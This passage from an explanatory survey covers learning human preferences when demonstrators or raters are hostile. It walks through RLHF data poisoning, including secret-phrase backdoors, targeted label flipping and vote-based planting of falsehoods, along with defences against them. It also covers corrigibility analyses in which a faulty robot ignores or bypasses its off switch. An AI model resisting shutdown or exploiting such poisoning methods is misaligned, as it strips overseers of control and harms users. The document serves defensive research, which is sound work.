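Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, to infer a person's reward, a program needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation cannot supply these assumptions, but people can infer each other's intentions because they share many of them.

One such assumption is noisy rationality, under which people usually choose what they themselves prefer, so it rules out the explanation that someone consistently acts against their own wishes. Colin satisfies it, since he wants Ruth's medicine to spoil and acts to make that happen. He breaks a separate assumption, that the demonstrator wants what is good for the principal. The robot can therefore infer Colin's wishes correctly and still be wrong to follow them when acting for Ruth.

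An observer who could see how a person reasons might not need to guess what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. An observer could tell these opposite motives apart by seeing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But the observer would have to know what each step in her reasoning stands for, and a household robot can't see any of Colin's reasoning.

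Designers can also train a program on people whose rewards they already know. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour, using many examples labelled with the reward behind each one. The method doesn't need a theory of how people act, so the network can learn from very poor demonstrations or even gestures. In principle, examples of saboteurs labelled with their victims' rewards would teach it to infer those rewards from sabotage. But the method is guaranteed to work only if the people the network later observes behave like those in the training data, and somebody has to decide whose rewards to use as labels.

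The problem also affects programs that only imitate. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner that sees an expert's actions after an unknown process has altered them. Without assumptions about the alterations, the learner may be unable to work out the original actions, even if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. With suitable assumptions, an algorithm that can keep interacting with its environment recovers a good policy.

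### Estimating how reliable each demonstrator is

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that learns a task while estimating how skilled each demonstrator is at each point in it, instead of assuming that everyone is equally good. The program can then give each person more weight where they are more skilled. The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, including chess and robot control, with an average gain of 7 per cent. It assumes that the demonstrators share a goal and differ only in skill.

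Beliaev and Pedarsani's later method also allows for people who are mistaken about the goal. It gives each demonstrator a bias, which is the difference between their own reward and the shared one, and a precision, which measures how consistently they pick what they think is best. (Beliaev and Pedarsani write precision as β, which has the opposite meaning in the off-switch game, where a higher β means noisier choices.) The program guesses the shared reward, predicts what each person would do, and compares the predictions with the demonstrations. If someone's demonstrations earn less than it predicted, measured by its estimate of their own reward, it lowers their precision, so that they count for less in the shared reward. It then repeats the process.

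In a simulated grid world with five flawed demonstrators, this method did 30.3 per cent better on average than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning across 121 combinations of precision and bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani also tested it on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft. When the demonstrators were both imprecise and biased, their average score was 0.46 times the best demonstrator's. A standard method scored 0.68 times the best demonstrator's score and their method scored 1.28 times, so it outperformed every demonstrator.

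These demonstrators were flawed but not hostile. In the grid world, their biases were random and centred on zero, so they tended to cancel out, whereas Colin's bias always points away from what Ruth wants. The program also can't set anyone's precision below zero, so it can treat Colin as acting at random, but precision alone can't represent someone who reliably chooses worse actions over better ones.

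This limit can still protect Ruth if she supplies most of the data. The grid-world program first fits one shared reward to everyone's data, then adjusts individual precisions and biases. If that first estimate is close to Ruth's reward, Colin's demonstrations score badly under it and his precision falls towards zero. If most of the data comes from Colin, the same procedure lowers Ruth's precision instead.

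The program could instead explain Colin's demonstrations by giving him a large bias, but it could equally well take his reward as the shared one and give Ruth the large bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is among those that fit best, but others fit equally well, so they add a penalty for large biases. Suppose Ruth and her neighbour each have a reward of 1 for the fridge, Colin has −1, and all three are equally precise. If the penalty grows with the square of the bias, the shared reward with the smallest total penalty is their average, 1/3, which correctly favours the fridge. If Colin records demonstrations under two more names, the average becomes −1/5, and the robot chooses the windowsill.

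Beliaev and Pedarsani describe their main insight as using information about who supplied each piece of data. This is an improvement when the teachers are honest but vary in skill. Against Colin, who uses three names, the program must also link those names to one man.

### Outvoting a hostile minority

Other methods limit the influence of demonstrations that don't fit with the rest, without estimating anyone's reliability. Many of them use behaviour cloning, in which a program copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward.

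In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) allow an adversary to change up to, but not including, half of the recorded actions in any way. Their method splits the records at random into small batches, measures how badly a candidate policy fits each batch, and uses the median batch instead of the average. If 5 per cent of the records are corrupt, each batch can hold up to six records. Nearly three-quarters of six-record batches contain no corrupt records, so the median stays within the range of the clean batches however extreme the corrupt ones are.

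Liu and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot learning to hop. With up to 20 per cent of the records corrupted, their program performed almost as well as ordinary behaviour cloning does on clean records, while ordinary cloning failed badly on the corrupted ones. Their rule limits each batch to at most 1/(3ε) records, where ε is the corrupt share. A batch must contain at least one record, so the rule can be met only if no more than a third of the records are corrupt.

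Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, give each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1 and choose the weights that make the remaining behaviour as predictable as possible. The designer fixes in advance the minimum number of demonstrations they think are trustworthy, and the weights must add up to that number. Suppose the number is two, and two demonstrations show medicine going into the fridge while a third shows it going on the windowsill. The only weights that remove all disagreement are 1 for each fridge demonstration and 0 for the windowsill one.

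In a grid of 25 squares, the program had to learn a route from one corner to the opposite one. With two correct demonstrations and one adversarial one, it gave the adversarial one no weight and reached 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per cent when all the demonstrations were correct. With two correct demonstrations and three random ones, it reached 92 per cent. It could reject the random majority because random demonstrations are inconsistent with each other.

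However, hostile demonstrators can agree with each other. Hussein and colleagues also tested two control tasks, driving a car up a hill and swinging a jointed pendulum upwards. They made adversarial demonstrations by altering an expert's actions, for instance by swapping the car's two moves. The program kept its performance when one adversarial demonstration was mixed with several good ones. Once the adversarial demonstrations outnumbered the good ones, it did no better than ordinary cloning, and every method they tested behaved almost at random.

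These methods treat the majority's behaviour as the expert's. That is reasonable if most of the records come from Ruth and a few have been tampered with. If Colin has lived in her house for longer than the robot observed her, most of the records are his, and the program discards hers as outliers.

### Keeping the good parts of a demonstration

A saboteur may alter only part of a demonstration, so Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, cuts each demonstration into two or three parts and decides separately which to keep. The program compares each part with demonstrations known to be good, measuring how often the two take the same actions in the same situations and how far apart their paths are. A classifier trained on these measurements accepts or rejects the part. The program still keeps a rejected part if it earns nearly as much reward as the good demonstrations, since it may show a new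 way of doing the task.

Dasgupta tested the method on Lunar Lander with sets of 1,000 demonstrations. He altered 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the demonstrations in each set, and 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the actions in each altered one. These are some of the median scores with demonstrations cut into two parts:

| Demonstrations altered | Actions altered in each | Where | Score without repair | Score with repair |
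|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | end | 269 | 269 |
| 60% | 60% | end | −17 | 270 |
| 90% | 30% | end | 128 | 276 |
| 90% | 90% | end | −528 | 269 |
| 90% | 90% | beginning | −549 | 269 |

The high scores after repair come mostly from the good demonstrations the program already had. In 12 of the 27 settings reported for two-part demonstrations, the program rejected both parts and scored 268.76 every time, which suggests that it learned from the good set alone. In six settings it kept one part and rejected the other, and its scores averaged about 270. In the remaining nine, only 30 per cent of the demonstrations had been altered, and the program did well without any repair. Salvaging the good parts therefore added almost nothing to the score in this game, though it could matter more where good demonstrations are scarce.

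The method also uses the game's true score to label the classifier's training examples and to overrule its rejections. A robot trying to infer Ruth's reward has no such score. Dasgupta says a human has to choose the good demonstrations, and expects a clever adversary to adapt once it sees its attacks fail.

### Intersecting the rewards that each demonstrator allows

None of these methods can learn much if every demonstrator is poor at most of the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that any demonstrator is good overall. The designer declares an allowance for each demonstrator, which is the most their behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The program then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their allowance.

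The main experiment used a grid of 400 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and otherwise took the ordinary route. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the reward the program had learned, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that fits one reward to everybody's data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because most of the data showed people missing shortcuts.

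They found a similar result with a small language model that had to learn five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each understood only one. The model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the standard method and 50 per cent for guessing.

These demonstrators were ignorant, not hostile, and the allowances were large enough. The method's guarantees require that no allowance rules out the true reward. Suppose instead that one allowance is too small. Let the fridge be worth r to Ruth and the windowsill 1 − r, with a true value of r = 0.9. Ruth always uses the fridge, and an allowance of 0.1 for her means that r is at least 0.45. Colin always uses the windowsill, and the same allowance for him means that r is at most 0.55. The program therefore places r between 0.45 and 0.55 and wrongly infers that Ruth hardly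 cares where her medicine goes.

The correct allowance for Colin is 0.8, which permits any r up to 0.9. This keeps the true reward in the set of possible rewards, but the robot learns very little from Colin's demonstrations. Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set, so a single allowance that is too small can permanently remove the true reward, however many honest people demonstrate afterwards. This makes the method more fragile than a majority vote when one person lies about how good he is.

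If the designer knows that one demonstrator is better than another, the program can use that as well. If Ruth's behaviour is known to be worth at least 0.5 more than Colin's, r must be at least 0.75, so his sabotage now helps the robot learn what she wants. When nobody knows the right allowances, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the program performs. But the designer then has to decide whether Ruth or Colin judges that performance.

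### Starting from one trusted teacher

A few demonstrations that certainly come from Ruth would settle much of this. Suppose the robot sees her put the medicine in the fridge and a stranger put it on the windowsill. At first it thinks the stranger is equally likely to be honest or opposed. An honest stranger, like Ruth, chooses the better place 95 per cent of the time, and an opposed one chooses it 5 per cent of the time. An honest stranger would therefore disagree with her about 10 per cent of the time and an opposed one about 90 per cent. After seeing them disagree, the robot is about 90 per cent sure that he is opposed, and a second disagreement on another task raises this to about 99 per cent. It can then learn from his other demonstrations by treating the option he chooses as probably the worse one.

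This fails if Colin knows what Ruth has already shown the robot. He can copy her on those tasks and sabotage the ones she hasn't demonstrated. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes a branch of reinforcement learning that trains programs to mislead observers about their goals through their behavior, and calls it the dual, or mirror image, of inverse reinforcement learning. An attacker could use such a program to look for the sabotage that is hardest to notice. The robot can safely rely on a stranger only for tasks that Ruth has already taught it, which are the tasks it needs the least help with.

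The robot also can't tell from the demonstrations which ones are Ruth's, because the test works equally well with anyone as the trusted teacher. If Colin makes the first recordings and the robot accepts them as Ruth's, then after two disagreements it will be about 99 per cent sure that Ruth is the saboteur.

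## Preference ratings from hostile or strategic raters

Ruth can at least watch who teaches her robot, but the companies that train language models learn from large numbers of strangers, most of whom only say which of two answers they prefer. To sabotage one of these models, Colin needs only an account on a rating platform.

### How comparisons train a language model

A language model trained only to predict text will reproduce whatever its training data contained, including the harmful parts. Developers usually correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes as the dominant technique. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty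 for changing too much from its starting point.

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores to choices:

probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the noisily rational human of the off-switch game with β = 1 and the gap between the scores in place of U. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters choose A nine times in ten, the gap is about 2.2, the log-odds of the choice (the natural logarithm of 9). *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ideal language model's odds of giving A rather than B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/τ), where τ (tau) is the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer method, trains the language model on the comparisons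 without a reward model, but its ideal result is the same.

The formula has no variable for who did the rating. Developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one set of scores, as though one person had made every choice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that mainstream reward models rely on this idealized rater, sometimes without their designers realizing it. The pooled rater has a position like H's, and anyone with an account can supply some of its ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if the raters are contractors who don't represent the public, the model optimizes whatever weighting of people's wishes the pool contains.

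### What reversed labels do to the scores

Suppose that raters prefer a careful answer to a careless one with probability 0.9, and that 20 per cent of them reverse their choices. (These calculations are illustrations, not published results.) The measured preference falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and its log-odds fall from 2.2 to 1.05. The careful answer still has the higher score, but by a smaller margin. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often and τ is 0.5, the trained model gives the careless answer 11 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent if no raters reversed their choices.

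When the reversals are spread at random over all the comparisons, the careful answer keeps the higher score until half of the labels are wrong. An attacker who targets a single topic needs to reverse only half of the labels on that topic. If the topic covers 1 per cent of 100,000 comparisons, that is 500 labels, or 0.5 per cent of the total. He needs only 400 if he can see the existing labels and flips only those that favour the better answer. The other 99 per cent of comparisons are unaffected, so the reward model's average accuracy hardly changes.

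Even 0.5 per cent is not a lower limit, because a reward model scores answers by features that many topics share, so labels on one subject can move its scores on another. Kusaka and colleagues calculated the fewest label flips needed to push a reward model to a chosen target. They showed that known attacks can often achieve the same effect with fewer flips, especially when the reward model has few features compared with the number of comparisons.

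### Experiments with poisoned ratings

The early experiments dealt with hidden triggers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who prefers harmful answers whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. On prompts with the phrase, the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell from 75 to 44 per cent when 0.5 per cent of the data was altered, and to about 30 per cent when 4 per cent was altered. On ordinary prompts, accuracy stayed normal even with 10 per cent of the data altered. Honest raters never use the secret phrase, so the attacker supplies every comparison that contains it.

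The finished language model was harder to corrupt. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel about 5 per cent of the data, or less if he kept to one harmful subject. He can label only the answers shown to raters, while the reward model scores everything the language model writes afterwards.

The effect of poisoned preference data also varies widely between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3 per cent of a preference dataset so that models would mention a chosen company or political subject after an innocuous phrase. Across 22 models, the average rise in mentions ranged from 0.67 to 81.34 percentage points, and most models behaved almost normally without the phrase. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. In a second attack, which made answers worse, the average damage score was 28.6 with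 a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, compared with 30.0 with ordinary DPO.

The share of bad data can be a misleading measure of how vulnerable a model is to poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which the model and its clean training data grew together while the number of poisoned examples stayed fixed. Attack success depended mainly on that number, even as the poisoned share shrank. The experiments used training data in general, not ratings, but ratings might behave similarly when an attacker targets a phrase that only he uses, because more honest comparisons on other subjects don't counteract his. On a topic that honest raters also cover, he needs more ratings as the dataset grows.

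Ordinary users can also corrupt a model, because many companies train on the approving and disapproving votes people give in everyday use. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that hundreds of malicious votes can plant false claims or insecure coding habits. The user chooses the questions and the votes but cannot write the model's answers. To find the upper limit of such an attack, the researchers put poisoned examples directly into the training data, so that they made up 10 per cent of the 2,000 examples. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93 per cent of open questions, while its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9. One user would normally contribute far less than a tenth of the examples to a commercial model, but there may be no honest votes to counter an obscure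 falsehood.

### Why the usual check misses the damage

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on a standard dataset with between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels swapped at random. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16.3 per cent of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6 per cent for the larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap for a preference held with probability 0.9 would halve at about 19 per cent.

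Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the answer that raters preferred. Swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered that accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu then used the corrupted reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half the labels swapped chose no better than chance, yet the scores it gave its choices kept rising as the number of answers grew. Statistical tests can detect even 10 per cent corruption, but they need several trained models or a reference model known to be clean, which developers seldom have.

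It also matters which labels are wrong. These figures show how often the smaller reward model's preferences flipped:

| Labels swapped | Preferences that flipped |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 11% |
| 30%, on the clearest comparisons | 23% |
| 30%, on the closest calls | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

A saboteur does best on close calls, which are also the comparisons where a wrong label looks most like an honest difference of opinion.

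Honest raters may not notice if somebody changes their answers. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and, in four trials per person, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They didn't object in 91 per cent of these trials, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. An attacker who controls the rating page can therefore take over the human role without recruiting dishonest raters, and asking raters to confirm their choices would probably not expose the attack.

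Accidental errors in preference data have reached this scale. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Raters who exaggerate

A strategic rater wants the model to suit him and doesn't mean to harm it, but he misreports his preferences when that moves the model closer to what he wants. A developer can remove this incentive with a strategyproof rule for combining ratings, under which each rater does best by reporting honestly. But the rule also gives a hostile rater a reason to report his hostile preferences accurately, and those preferences then count toward the result.

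Ordinary pooling of ratings is not strategyproof, meaning that raters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, proves that ordinary pooling amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point for every option that a voter ranks below it. Suppose that three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none, so the reward model scores A highest. If the two raters who prefer B falsely rank C above A, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes learning a range of possible scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree.

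Fitting a separate reward to each rater and summing the rewards can make exaggeration easier. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example with two raters, one who cares only about brevity and one who cares only about politeness. Answer A contains half a unit of each, and answer B contains three-quarters of a unit of brevity and no politeness. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater claims to dislike politeness as much as he likes brevity, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. By their true preferences, the first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

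Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under such a method a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody, including the rater.

### The price of honest ratings

Strategyproof methods avoid this but can lose a great deal of value. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that for any strategyproof method with k raters, there are preferences for which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total, however much data it has. The proof uses Gibbard's theorem. For example, if the rule makes one of ten raters a dictator and the other nine want the opposite, the outcome goes against all nine.

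They compromise by estimating each rater's weights separately and taking the median for each feature. Suppose five raters put weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on politeness. The mean and the median are both 0.4. If the last rater reports 5 instead, the mean rises to 1.28 but the median stays at 0.4. The first rater wants a lower weight than 0.4, but he can move the median only by reporting more than 0.4, which raises it.

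The median has this property only if the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. The protection can fail if, for example, more politeness always means less brevity. Estimation errors also let raters gain something by lying. That gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many from each rater. Adding raters improves the guarantee on the quality of the result, but one error term in the guarantee grows in proportion to their number. To keep that term constant when the number of raters doubles, each must again supply four times as many comparisons.

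The median limits the influence of each account, but one person can open several. If the rater who reports 5 opens two more accounts and reports 5 from each, the median rises only to 0.5. With five accounts against the four honest ones, he can set the median to any value.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about pooling in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the training questions resemble those the model will face later. A pooled model then affects people's welfare exactly as if it answered each question by drawing a rater at random and doing what that rater would choose, so a rater who supplies a tenth of the labels in effect decides a tenth of the answers. If raters never make mistakes, none of them can gain by lying.

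This is compatible with the Borda result because the two apply to different uses of the scores. The two raters who pretended to like C gained because the language model always gave the top-scoring answer. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the answers vary at random in proportion to the votes, so a false vote for C makes C more likely in cases where those raters prefer A. Training with a weak penalty, such as τ = 0.5, moves a language model away from proportional answers and towards the top-scoring one.

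Letting random raters decide can also be wasteful. If a few people care strongly about one outcome and most people slightly prefer the opposite, the majority usually gets its way, and the total loss has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. They also describe a rule that maximizes the total while guaranteeing everybody a minimum. On ratings from 2,387 people, the guarantee lowered the average because of what it took to protect a small number of raters.

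Guaranteeing every rater a minimum outcome would be dangerous if one were hostile. Suppose Ruth and an impostor with opposite preferences both rate the model, and the rule guarantees that neither will do worse than with random answers. Any gain for her is a loss for him, so the rule can meet both guarantees only by giving her nothing better than random answers.

Two other proposals tie influence to something a liar can't easily change. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits how much a group can gain by manipulation according to its true share of the population, so a small group can gain little. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts crowd workers' weights over time so that honest feedback earns them more influence or pay in the long run. This could deter a worker who wants the money, but someone who mainly wants to spoil the model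 may accept the loss.

### Training that tolerates bad labels

Other methods limit the damage from wrong labels without modelling the raters' motives. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds an error term for each comparison to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a penalty that keeps most of these terms at zero. Training can then treat a label as a mistake instead of distorting the scores to fit it. This method beat standard training on every task tested. Its proof requires the number of bad labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so it does not cover hostile raters who supply a steady 1 per cent of the labels. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gave the first guarantees against an adversary who controls a fixed share of the data.

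*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents the newest defence, which removes the K comparisons whose labels would change the training signal most if reversed. K is the most labels that the defender thinks an attacker could have flipped. In a simple class of models, the size of the change depends only on how much the two answers differ, so the defender can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. A softer version keeps the K comparisons but reduces their weight.

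The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30 per cent of the labels flipped, measuring the distance between the trained model and one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for full removal. This is the easiest case for the defence, because the attacker flipped the same comparisons that the defence removes. Against an attacker who aimed for a particular target model, the researchers also added a penalty for moving away from the starting point. With the penalty, the distance was 0.118 with removal and 0.130 without it.

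The defence's guarantee fails if K is too low, and the program discards good data if K is too high. In tests on three datasets, the defence did better than ordinary DPO when 20 to 30 per cent of labels were false, but with fewer false labels it could do more harm than the attack. It also removes comparisons between very different answers, so it may keep many of the close comparisons that did the most damage in Wu's experiment.

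### Screening the raters

A developer who records who gave each label can also estimate how reliable each rater is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives every rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they report each verdict for each true preference. The program alternates between estimating the true preferences and updating the tables, then gives more weight to comparisons with reliable labels. If a rater's table shows that he tends to report the opposite of the true preference, the program reverses his choices. The method of Beliaev and Pedarsani can at worst treat such a rater as choosing at random.

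The method assumes that a single true preference exists, and again it can't tell a reward from its opposite. If three raters always disagree with two others, either group could be the saboteurs. If a program trusts the majority and Colin runs three of the five accounts, it will treat the two honest raters' choices as evidence for the opposite preference.

Golden questions, which are test questions with known answers, give the developer an independent check on raters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses them to detect careless raters, whom it models on a scale from random clicking to full attention. But a saboteur can pay full attention and lie only on one topic. If that topic makes up 1 per cent of comparisons and the developer scatters 50 golden questions over all topics, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them covers it. If one does,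 his single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

Companies can't easily set tests for ordinary users, so *Users as Annotators* (2025) has them compare answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Users who usually prefer the stronger model's answers are probably paying attention, and the method keeps only their votes. A strategic rater like Colin can earn a good record by preferring those answers too, so that his votes on the topic he cares about are also kept.

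Screening for consistency also changes the results when nobody is hostile. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that less consistent raters tended to judge content as less harmful. Removing them from small groups of raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The raters' demographics, politics and psychology explained almost none of the inconsistency. Researchers don't yet know whether such filtering produces better reward models. It does give more influence to consistent raters, who can include hostile raters patient enough to answer consistently.

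## Settling who is in charge by rule

Screening raters, weighting demonstrators and looking at faces all leave a robot with only a probability that it is serving the right person. A designer can instead settle part of the question with a rule. The simplest such rule is a fixed shutdown rule, which makes the robot stop on command regardless of its beliefs about anyone's preferences.

### A switch that works when the reward is wrong

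*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows why a robot that learns preferences may need such a rule. In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human recommends an option. A robot with the right reward function learns θ from her recommendation and chooses the better option.

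One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus. It calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54, so it always chooses that option. In the 5 per cent of games where the robot has the error and θ = 1, the human loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. No game is worth more than 2 to her, so her average is negative whatever she does, and at best about −1.05.

An off switch alone doesn't help. The faulty robot starts on the risky option, reaches a point where the human can order it to shut down, and carries on because it values carrying on at 54 and shutting down at 0. This can happen even if the robot has learned θ perfectly. The theorem about deferring to a rational human does not apply because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about her reward are correct.

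Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told. The human recommends the safe option and orders a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one anyway. She gets 1 from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, an average of 0.9. (She can do better by allowing the risky option when θ is 0, which raises the average to 1.45.)

If the robot can reach the risky payoff by a path that bypasses the switch, the faulty robot takes that path and the average is negative again. Carey tries two repairs. The first is a large reward for shutting down, which makes every robot shut down, including the working ones, so the game is worth 0. The second, utility indifference, gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. This restores the 0.9 if the detour leaves the robot slightly worse off. If the detour leaves it slightly better off, for instance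 because it can use the switch's parts for something else, the faulty robot takes the detour and the repair fails.

Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a module small and simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously. This module should override the rest of the robot, which should have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks it feasible to describe such a system within assistance games, but does not do so.

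### Mistaking two people for one

Carey's sign error represents a wide range of mistakes in a robot's model, and leaving out the identity variable is one of them. The calculations for Ruth and Colin in this section are illustrations, not published results.

Suppose the robot's reward function is correct, θ is 1 for Ruth, and the robot expects one human choice in a hundred to be random. While Ruth is out, Colin recommends the risky option twice. The robot takes both recommendations as hers and puts the probability that θ is 1 at about 1 in 40,000. As the robot is starting work, Ruth comes home and orders it to shut down. Her order raises the probability to about 0.75 per cent, but the robot would choose to stop only above 3.8 per cent. It carries on and she loses 50, whereas a robot hard-coded to stop when ordered would have stopped.

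A fixed shutdown rule can make up for a missing identity variable, as long as Ruth reaches the switch. If an opposed impostor is alone with the robot, he controls the switch under the rule. He recommends the risky option when θ is 1, and when θ is 0 he lets the robot start and then shuts it down. Ruth's payoff then averages −25, against 1.45 when she is in charge, so the game is worth playing only if she is in charge more than about 94.5 per cent of the time.

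Another of Carey's examples comes even closer to this error. A robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always chooses the good one. The robot predicts her choices perfectly, passes the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed, and from then on performs the bad action. A robot without an identity variable can similarly treat two people as one and still predict the orders of "the human" quite well.

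### Rewards in strict order

Nayebi tries to build obedience to the switch into the reward itself. He starts from a definition that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from pressing the button, doesn't get the button pressed itself, passes these properties on to any agents it creates, and otherwise does its job. Nayebi argues that no single reward function can secure all of this in every setting. He therefore uses five separate reward terms, in order of priority:

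1. waiting for the human's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible changes
5. doing the task

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never outweigh a breach of the rules above it. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1, any irreversible change scores at least half a point lower than making no such change, and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. The first term gives 1 for waiting and −1 for acting, so waiting is 20 points ahead. Truthfulness, irreversibility and the task can together shift the total by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points, and the switch-access term never favours acting, so the robot always waits.

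This argument doesn't depend on how sure the robot is or how reliable the human is, so the thresholds of the off-switch game no longer apply, and the robot doesn't stop asking when it is confident. But it would also wait for a toddler's decision in a self-driving car.

Nayebi's guarantee for a single round also covers robots that learn the five terms imperfectly. The chance of a breach is at most a fixed multiple of the combined error (3.2 times, with the weights above). His theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks, because it excludes almost any robot that plans ahead. It requires the smallest safety margin, which is less than the fourth weight, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. That sum is more than four times the fourth weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, meaning that a reward in the next round counts for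 less than a ninth of the same reward now. Larger weights don't help, because the margin and the sum grow together.

In these theorems, the human is whoever answers. Nayebi proves that a corrigible robot can still leave people worse off on average, and his guarantee that they benefit holds only if the human is vigilant and cautious, as Carey and Everitt also require. An opposed impostor is not vigilant, because they never stop a harmful plan. With Ruth's old papers, a robot that always waits benefits her only if she is the person at the switch more than 22 per cent of the time, and none of the five terms gives it a reason to check whether she is.

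### Stop for anyone, act only for the rightful principal

A robot could obey an order to stop from anybody but an order to act only from the rightful principal. It would then need to know who is speaking only when ordered to act.

In Carey's game with the hard-coded switch, Colin can reduce Ruth's payoff to 0 under this rule, but no lower. If she is in charge 90 per cent of the time, she averages 1.31, compared with −1.20 if the robot acts for both of them. These figures are for a robot that always recognizes her. If the robot's check accepts her 95 per cent of the time and Colin 5 per cent of the time, and the robot does nothing for anyone it rejects, she still averages 1.11.

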